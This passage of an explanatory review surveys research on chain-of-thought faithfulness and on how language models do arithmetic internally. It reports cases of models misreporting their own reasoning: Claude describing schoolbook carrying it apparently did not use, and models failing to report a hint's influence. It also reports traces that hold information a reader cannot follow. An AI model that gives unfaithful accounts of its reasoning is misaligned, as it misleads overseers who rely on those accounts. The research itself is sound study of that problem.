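| Eight false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26 | Not given | 69.3% |
| None | Not given | 35.0% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. The first claim seems right, because the eight false sums can't have taught the model any mathematics. But the model already knew some mathematics from its initial training. The researchers also scored only its answers, so the reasoning it learned under GRPO could have been invalid too. Eight correct sums led to just 60.9%, which is probably due to chance with such small training sets and not a reason to prefer false sums.

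Rewarding the steps as well as the final answer can lead to better answers. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems in which a program can check each inference. Their method beat strong alternatives by an average of 6.39% with Qwen3 and 5.00% with Llama-3.1 across six tests.

### Manatees and remainders

The mathematics study uses iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems along with their solutions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created it to study whether models learn to reason. Puduppully and colleagues used it to check traces, and give this example, here slightly reworded:

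Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so that numbers stay small. The solution takes five operations:

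- Ilea per manatee: w = 18
- Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- Glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16
- Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem doesn't include the number of organs per manatee, so the solver has to work out that glands and ilea are both organs and add their counts.

The checker tests that the trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Writing m = A + w would fail the test of quantities, even though A and Q are both 21. The checker doesn't test whether a step combines its quantities in the right way, so a valid trace can still end in a wrong answer.

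Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. With correct training traces, these were the results:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had an invalid trace. Just over half of these traces (384) passed every syntax and arithmetic check, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice anything wrong. Most of the others didn't parse, for example because the model used a letter it had never defined.

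Many of the errors were harmless. In 234 cases, the model used the wrong quantity but got the same value, as with A and Q. That substitution is arguably not a mistake, since the two are given as equal in the problem. In another 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. Counting the same-value cases as valid lowers the share of correct answers with an invalid trace from 31.6% to about 22%.

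These models were also weaker than the original ones. Puduppully and colleagues followed the recipe of Ye and colleagues, but their models gave a right answer with a valid trace on only 39.7% of problems with 23 operations, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported. If 76.8% of the original model's answers were right and had valid traces, at most 23.2% could have been right with invalid ones, so its share of invalid traces must have been lower than 31.6%, and was probably much lower. The two groups agree that accuracy falls as problems get longer, but how quickly valid traces disappear seems to depend on how well the model has learned the task.

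### Swapped and scrambled traces in mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on swapped traces, on traces with a scrambled beginning, and without traces. To scramble a trace, they shuffled all the tokens in the first 10% to 100% of its sentences. The table gives the share of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would get about 15% right, because zeros are common in these problems.

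| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

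The swapped model's 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations but only 37% of those with ten, while the model with no trace solved 58%. Overall, swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces on this task, whereas in the mazes they raised the Wilson model from 10.0% to 83.3%.

None of the models trained on scrambled traces wrote a valid trace either, but that means less than it seems to, because one unreadable block makes the whole trace invalid even if every later sentence is correct. Scrambling 10% of the sentences usually affects only one or two per trace, and these often just copy a number from the problem.

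With 30%, the model still did much better than it would have with no trace. In one case, it began with a jumble of words, letters and numbers, then wrote a clear sentence that used B = 13 and later one that used K = 22. No readable sentence had defined either letter, but both values were right. The model had apparently stored them in the jumble, or worked them out while writing it. A trace can therefore contain information that the model uses but a reader can't follow.

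### Why the content mattered more in mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how many steps must be done in sequence. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, while the harder mathematics problems needed longer chains of operations, each using an earlier result. When a chain is too long for the model's layers to compute, the model needs the intermediate results written out, and a trace from another problem doesn't contain them.

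This agrees with the theory that written tokens serve as memory, and with the results on short problems. If a model can do four operations in its layers, what it writes first doesn't matter. It does matter at 15 operations, where the swapped model was barely better than one that always answers 0.

The form of the answer may matter too. A path through a maze is a long list of moves, and the path itself could serve as working because the model can base each move on the ones it has already written. In iGSM the answer is a single number, so all the working has to come before it. Qwen scored 99.7% on Wilson mazes without any trace, which shows that a model can find these paths without writing out a search first. A closer comparison would test the swapped maze models on mazes that need longer searches.

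### Planning, or a habit from training

Ye and colleagues drew a much more positive conclusion from iGSM. Their models got every step right on 99% of new problems of the usual length and on many longer ones. The models can't have memorised the solutions, because even the easier version of iGSM has at least seven billion solution patterns at its longest training length, and the test problems used patterns absent from the training data.

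The solutions were also almost always as short as possible, leaving out quantities the model could have computed but didn't need, such as the walruses. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that the model plans before it writes. In support, they found that a probe of the model's internal state could identify which quantities the answer needed before the model had written a word. When the model did compute something unnecessary, the probe had usually already marked that quantity as needed.

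Puduppully and colleagues doubt that short solutions show planning. The training solutions were all as short as possible, so the model could have learned to imitate their length. When they trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were as short as possible, compared with 99.9% for the original model. But a model trained on longer solutions would be expected to write longer ones, and the result doesn't explain how the original model identified which quantities to leave out.

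Their other argument does offer an explanation. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in the chain, which nothing else depends on. A model could leave out the walruses just by working towards the end of the chain, without considering the question.

To test this, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, as if the manatee problem had asked only for the number of glands. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were needed to answer the original question, so most of the extra steps evidently came from habit. But over 90% of correct solutions had no extra steps, so the model usually adjusted to the new question instead of always working to the end of the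 chain.

### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against calling these tokens "thinking", partly on the basis of the maze results. They accept that the tokens improve answers and that some may happen to make sense, but they object that users can't rely on the tokens making sense as a reason to trust an answer.

They suggest thinking of a chain of thought as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, a useful addition PA is one that makes a correct solution more likely:

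P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

This condition doesn't require PA to make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

The group has similar evidence from models already trained on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, incorrect traces with correct answers led to better results than correct traces did. They also found that DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering traces were the best material for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

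Trace length is also a poor guide to how hard a model is working. The Wilson model wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, but on Searchformer mazes, trace length was almost unrelated to difficulty. In an experiment from *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a model trained on Wilson mazes solved five of 100 grids with no walls around the start and goal, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

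Such text can also mislead people. In one of the group's studies, participants who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more if they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the solution itself and letting developers train models to write whatever tokens work best.

The mathematics results weaken part of this argument. For a problem with 20 operations, an addition to the prompt apparently helps only if it contains that problem's own intermediate values, which are much of what people mean by showing their working. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, themselves say that the meaning of traces seems to matter for harder problems.

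The models in all these experiments are tiny, which is an obvious objection. Valmeekam and colleagues reply that researchers can control the training data and check every step only with a small model in an artificial task. They compare this to biologists using simple organisms to study processes they can't isolate in larger ones. That justifies the method, but the results for Qwen show how much the findings can change with a larger model already trained on ordinary text.

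When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about critical papers from the summer of 2025, he dismissed them as "scientific" only in "big, big air quotes". The researchers Quanta interviewed, on both sides, accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Puduppully and colleagues likewise say that frontier models would need direct testing, which outsiders can't easily do because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' full chains of thought.

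## Looking inside the model: how it does arithmetic and how it says it does

Developers can examine what their own models compute, even when outsiders can't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of its examples is the sum 36 + 59, which the model answered without writing any steps.

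### Two paths to 95

The researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that match something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". They found two paths that run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. One feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. This feature works like one entry in the table of one-digit additions that most people memorise.

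The two paths can give the answer together, though neither can alone. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the true sum, and the model has no separate step for carrying. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is ten too low.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a valid trace of the addition method taught in schools, but apparently not a faithful account of how Claude got the answer. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as in the bare sum.

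### Why the skill and the explanation can differ

A language model learns to add and learns to explain addition from different pieces of text. Training on "36 + 59 = 95" strengthens whatever internal computation makes "95" more likely. Training on a person's explanation of a sum strengthens whatever makes the next word of the explanation more likely, and people usually explain sums by carrying. Predicting both kinds of text doesn't require the model's explanation to match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues give essentially this account of the mismatch. The training text also contained no description of the model's own method, because nobody knew about the two paths when they wrote it.

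Further training might help models describe their internal workings accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether it can, and whether a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. Without such training, a model's explanation of how it did a sum may only reflect what it has learned about how people do sums.

### What the tracing leaves out

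A single neuron in a language model often has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly. The researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining how those patterns arise. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, which the researchers test by changing features in Claude itself.

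One of these tests used a list of academic references. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

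The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation. So the graph doesn't rule out that some part of Claude carries the 1, though it makes it unlikely that Claude reached 95 mainly by carrying.

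### Numbers on circles

Outside researchers can do similar work on models with public weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three of them on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. The combined shape is a kind of helix. The periods that mattered most were 2, 5, 10 and 100, which give these positions for 36 and 59:

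| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To add two numbers, a model could add their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. It resembles what Claude does, in that the small circles give the last digit and the large one gives the approximate size.

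They tested the helix by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum, changed the first number, and then put the original number's activations back. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Using a fitted helix with only nine components instead raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many components raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the original activations.

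The most important step is still missing. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how. They suggest that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

which may be right. But researchers have found small networks that get from the same kind of circles to the same answers by another method, called "Pizza", so the circles alone don't show that a model uses the Clock.

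The circles also seem to matter less in at least one newer model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found the directions in a model's activations that control its answer, then changed only the ones that fitted circles best. In Llama3.1-8B, this had 84% of the effect of changing them all, compared with only 23% in Google's Gemma4-12B-it.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, but it seems to compute the whole answer first. Juan and colleagues took pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and replaced one with the other in a part of the activations that hardly affects the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second changed to match the substituted number.

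### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by running an algorithm or remembering the answers.

They first patched each part of the model to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

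The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder, or to one of the two numbers being in some range. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they raise its score the most. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind.

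Patterns in plots may not affect the model's answers, so the researchers also switched neurons off. Disabling a few of the heuristics that applied to a problem greatly reduced accuracy on it. The heuristics developed gradually over training and already explained most of the model's accuracy early on. Nikankin and colleagues say this makes a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

The heuristics and the circles may be two descriptions of the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum is odd implements a simple heuristic, and it also helps encode the sum's position on the circle with period 2.

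### One adding mechanism for sums and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. The paper tested the model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have answered by moving halfway round.

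The evidence for this comes from patching activations between different kinds of question. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They suggest that the extra hundred appears because answering questions about months never requires a hundreds digit.

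Patching also showed that Llama can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the tests on such questions, the patched sum was correct (30 in this example). In those cases, Llama had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month, which a tester couldn't have known from the wrong answer alone.

Most of the adding in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Without them, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. With only these 28 active in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. The neurons form groups with different periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with that period.

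The small circles seem to make the answer more precise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, which makes them easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, Llama became more likely to be off by one.

They could also change the month in Llama's answer by changing its position on the circles, but only when they made the circles about ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers did not study how Llama turns 14 into February, and they don't assume other models work the same way.

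### Symbols, word problems and code

A model may solve a problem written in one form and fail when the same problem is written in another. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 75% of a set of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 97% when they were written as Python code and 65% when they were written as word problems. This could mean that it uses different mechanisms for different forms.

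Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that each of three Llama models uses mostly the same neurons for arithmetic presented in three different forms. They identified the most important neurons for each form separately, then selected those that appeared in all three lists. Keeping only a few hundred of these shared neurons in each later layer preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them badly damaged it.

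They then took problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the shared neurons being in the wrong state, not from the model using different neurons. But the successful run had already computed the answer, and these neurons help to output it, so copying their states could correct the output even if the original fault was earlier, for example in reading the word problem. Also, on average, only 31% of the neurons matched exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three forms, although there was a lot of partial overlap.

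### Carrying as a matter of degree

Most of these studies used small numbers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, where carrying is harder to avoid. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into each column before it writes the columns to the right.

In ordinary addition, a carry is a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen represents something more gradual, which they call the carry potential:

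Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. In 166 + 266 + 366, both columns add up to 18, so Φ = 1.98 and the carry is still 1, though Φ is just below 2.

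If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off, it will still round 1.51 down to 1, but it may treat 1.98 as 2 and write 8 instead of 7 as the hundreds digit. The researchers modelled the error as random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry is about 34% when Φ is 1.98 and almost zero when it is 1.51. Qwen's actual error rate followed this pattern fairly well, rising sharply when Φ was near a whole number and falling in between (R² = 0.80).

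Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a higher or lower carry. The written digit changed as predicted, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was already close to a whole number. They then used probes to read the column total and the carry potential from the activations, and replaced Qwen's digit when it didn't match them. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Using the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised it to 96.0%, so the carry was the main source of error.

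The model seems to have roughly the right quantity but lose accuracy when rounding it. These errors differ from those of a model that has never learned some rare kind of carry. The results may not apply to models that, like Llama, read several digits as one token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a different account of Llama-like models, reporting that they process simple sums digit by digit.

### Do enough heuristics make an algorithm?

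Nikankin and colleagues argue that the heuristics do not form one coherent procedure, unlike the vertical addition that children learn. The heuristics have no order, and each covers only some numbers. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion about multiplication. They found that models learn easy shortcuts first and add more complicated ones as training goes on, but never learn the method itself.

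*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) says yes, at least for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. On this view, Llama's circuit is a general and reliable algorithm that happens to consist of parallel parts, which together determine an answer that each part alone leaves ambiguous. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats these findings as evidence that large models contain real circuits for addition, similar to those in small models trained only on addition.

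A parallel method, such as combining cup swaps in pairs, can still be an algorithm. A better test is whether the parts together guarantee the right answer on every input they are meant to handle. An exact last digit combined with an estimate that is always within 5 would pass, as would a set of heuristics that left no gaps. By this test, "reliable" slightly overstates the accuracy of Llama, which got 2% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong, and it would be wrong for GPT-J, which missed nearly 20%.

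Schoolbook addition also works on numbers of any length, because it repeats the same step. Most of the mechanisms described here handle numbers that fit in a single token, which in Llama means up to 999. We therefore can't infer much from two-digit sums about what a model will do with twenty digits. A model with this limit could still be using an algorithm, as an eight-digit calculator does.

### Represented but not used

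Several of these studies use linear probes to read quantities off a model's activations. But a model may not use a quantity that a probe can read, and *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes such a case.

They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The model gets a number N, a base B and a position D, counted from zero at the right. In base 7, for instance, 500 is 1313, because 500 = 1 × 343 + 3 × 49 + 1 × 7 + 3. The digit at position 2 is 3. The textbook formula is

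digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

which means dividing N by Bᴰ, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder after dividing by B. Here 7² is 49, 500/49 is about 10.2, dropping the fraction leaves 10, and the remainder after dividing 10 by 7 is 3. Across three training runs, the models got 99.83% of new combinations of number and base right.

The researchers then trained probes to predict each of the textbook quantities from the activations. They scored the probes by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. At the token for D, the probes predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N/Bᴰ with 0.96. Predicting them directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25 and 0.50. So the model appeared to compute the power and the quotient at that token, where they could then be used to produce the answer.

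Patching tests whether it really passes them on. Darade and Thorat ran the model on one problem, but whenever the answer positions read from the token for D, they supplied what that token would have provided in another problem, the "donor". If the answer depends on the quotient from that token, changing N should change it. With a donor of 600, the quotient would be 12.2 instead of 10.2, and the answer should change from 3 to 5. The table illustrates the three kinds of donor, with the results for all the test problems of each kind:

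| Donor for "500, base 7, position 2" (answer 3) | Donor's answer | Kept the original answer | Switched to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, base 7, position 2 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 500, base 8, position 2 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 500, base 7, position 1 | 1 | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer changed only when the donor had a different position. The token for D therefore passed on which digit to find, but nothing about N or B that affected the answer, even though a probe could read N/Bᴰ there almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only about a fifth of the tested connections between tokens, the models still got 93.4% right, and N, B and D reached the answer by mostly separate routes.

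A quantity can be readable from a network without being useful, because the network mixes its inputs in many ways and some of the mixtures happen to resemble that quantity. Some of the textbook quantities were nearly as easy to read from untrained networks as from trained ones.

Darade and Thorat showed only that the model does not get the quotient from the place where the probes found it. They did not work out what happens at the answer positions, where the model could still divide and take a remainder, so they do not claim that it never uses the textbook method.

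The same caution applies to other probe results. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes can read sums, carries and digits from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in an orderly sequence, and takes this as evidence that the model computes in stages. It may do so, but Darade and Thorat also found an orderly sequence of readable quantities. The same weakness affects the evidence of planning from Ye and colleagues, who probed for which quantities a mathematics problem needs. Li, Guo and Andreas's study of shuffled objects provides stronger evidence because they used patching as well as probes.

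### What this can show about larger models

Internal evidence can show that a model's description of its method is wrong, as it did with Claude's claim to have carried the 1. It can also distinguish a failure to add from a failure to name the month, which checking the answers alone can't do. Showing that a model follows a given algorithm in general is much harder. That would require finding every step, showing that each one affects the next, and checking that the same mechanism works on other inputs. None of the studies of large models has done all of this, even for adding two numbers.

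Findings about one model may also not hold for another, as the difference between Llama and Gemma shows. Most of the models studied here have between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

The length of the text is another obstacle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At that rate, a chain of thought of several thousand words would take hundreds of hours to analyze.

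In nearly all of these experiments, the model also answered without writing out its working. If Claude writes out schoolbook addition before it answers, it can carry the 1 in the text, and its internal mechanism may only have to supply sums such as 6 + 9 = 15. Claude's description of its method could then be accurate, provided the answer depends on the 1 it wrote down.

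## Changing a written step to see whether the answer depends on it

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written working by changing a step and letting the model continue from there.

Suppose a model is calculating 47 × 36 by long multiplication. It has written the partial products, 6 × 47 = 282 and 30 × 47 = 1,410, but not yet their sum, 1,692. A researcher then changes 282 to 287. If the model adds the written partial products, it will write 1,697. If it has memorized the answer, or works it out internally without using the written lines, it will still write 1,692.

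The exact number matters. A model might write 1,702 because the change confused it, which would show that the edit had some effect. But we would expect a model that adds up its partial products to write 1,697.

### Early versions of the test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran several such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there.

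In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning but left the question unchanged, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was evidently using its written reasoning.

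The model used its reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of mostly school-level science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model probably didn't need to reason about the science, since it got 96% of the easiest set right with or without written steps. Reasoning can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it affected the answers more than on any set except algebra, but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

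Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model didn't seem to be storing information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. These models are several generations old, and their reasoning was very short by current standards.

### Do models add the numbers they write?

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used the multiplication test on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B-it. They prompted the models to write both partial products and then add them. They changed each partial product in turn by 1 to 9, up or down, and counted a model as using its working if its new sum was exactly right for the changed numbers in either case. Separately, they counted the original working as coherent if the partial products added up to the model's answer.

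| | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent working, which the model used | 12.2% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Coherent working, which the model did not use | 7.9% | 23.6% | 15.8% |
| Incoherent working, which the model used | 26.2% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Incoherent working, which the model did not use | 53.7% | 10.2% | 23.8% |
| Agreement score | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.759 |
| Correct answers | 34.7% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

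The agreement score compares the method a model appears to use on paper with the one it uses internally. It is a macro F1 score, the average of two F1 scores, one for "uses the working" and one for "doesn't use it". For each category,

F1 = 2 × (cases where both measures say yes) / (2 × that number + cases where only one does)

For Qwen, the first score is 2 × 58.4 / (2 × 58.4 + 23.6 + 7.9), or 0.79. The second is 2 × 10.2 / (2 × 10.2 + 23.6 + 7.9), or 0.39. Their average, the macro F1 score, is 0.59. It is lower than the 68.6% of cases in which the two measures agree because the rarer category counts as much as the more common one.

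In 23.6% of cases, Qwen wrote coherent working but didn't appear to use it. Hong and colleagues conclude that it recalled the answer. It may instead have multiplied the numbers internally. It may also have tried to add the changed numbers and made a mistake, because any answer other than the exact new sum counted as not using the working. Such mistakes are a bigger concern for Llama, whose partial products added up to its answer only about a fifth of the time even before anyone changed them.

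The score also counts arithmetic mistakes as a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. For 62 × 79, Qwen wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. If it was trying to add them, its trace is invalid but could still be faithful. In 26.2% of cases, Llama's working was incoherent but Llama did use it, and most of these cases may be arithmetic mistakes like this one. So although Llama and Qwen have almost the same score, Qwen's working probably misrepresents its method more often.

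The larger Qwen3-14B got more answers right than Qwen3-8B (80.5%) but followed the changed numbers less often (45.6% of cases, compared with 66.3%). This resembles the earlier finding about larger models, though Hong and colleagues don't generalize from one extra model on one task.

They also tested the three models on two other tasks. One used questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", where the model should first identify Justin Bieber. The other added a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question to see whether the model would report the hint's influence. Agreement scores were between 0.448 and 0.595. When a hint drove the answer, Llama and Gemma reported its influence in less than 30% of cases.

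### Training models to use their working

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to bring their writing and their internal methods closer together. Editing every response during training would have been slow, so for multiplication they trained a linear probe on the results of the edit test. The probe used the model's activations just before the sum to predict whether the model would follow a changed partial product. Across the three tasks, their probes were right about 83% to 91% of the time on new examples.

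To check whether the multiplication probe had only learned to recognise when the model was about to be right, the researchers compared cases where a model used its working but got the wrong answer with cases where it ignored its working and got the right one. A probe that detected only correctness would have scored the second group higher. The multiplication probe scored the first group higher, by 0.585 to 0.340 for Qwen and by 0.595 to 0.496 for Gemma, though the gap for Gemma is fairly small.

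They also compared the edit test's results with how much each model attended to the partial products while writing the sum. The two methods agreed on 73% of cases for Llama and 78% for Gemma. For Qwen, the methods agreed on 65%, but assuming that Qwen always used its working would have matched the edit test about 66% of the time, so the attention check adds almost nothing for Qwen.

Training rewarded the models for correct answers and for agreement between what they wrote and what the probe detected. With the best of three training methods, the multiplication score rose to 0.692 for Llama, 0.678 for Qwen and 0.870 for Gemma. The same training also raised accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points.

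In multiplication, the models used their working more after training. Hong and colleagues changed a partial product in the cases that had moved towards agreement during training. The change altered the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. Some increase was likely, because the researchers had selected cases whose classification had improved, and the increase across all the test problems was smaller.

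In the other two tasks, the equivalent figures hardly changed. The models mostly learned to report differently, for example by no longer mentioning a hint that had made no difference to the answer. Training on either of these tasks improved agreement on the other but had little effect on multiplication. Learning to describe a method more accurately seems to be a separate skill from learning to follow the method one has written down.

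### Steps that seem to make no difference

Long chains of thought contain many more steps than a multiplication, and some may not affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, added the words "The final result is" immediately after it, and recorded how likely the model was to give the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test is meant to detect steps that matter but repeat information found elsewhere.

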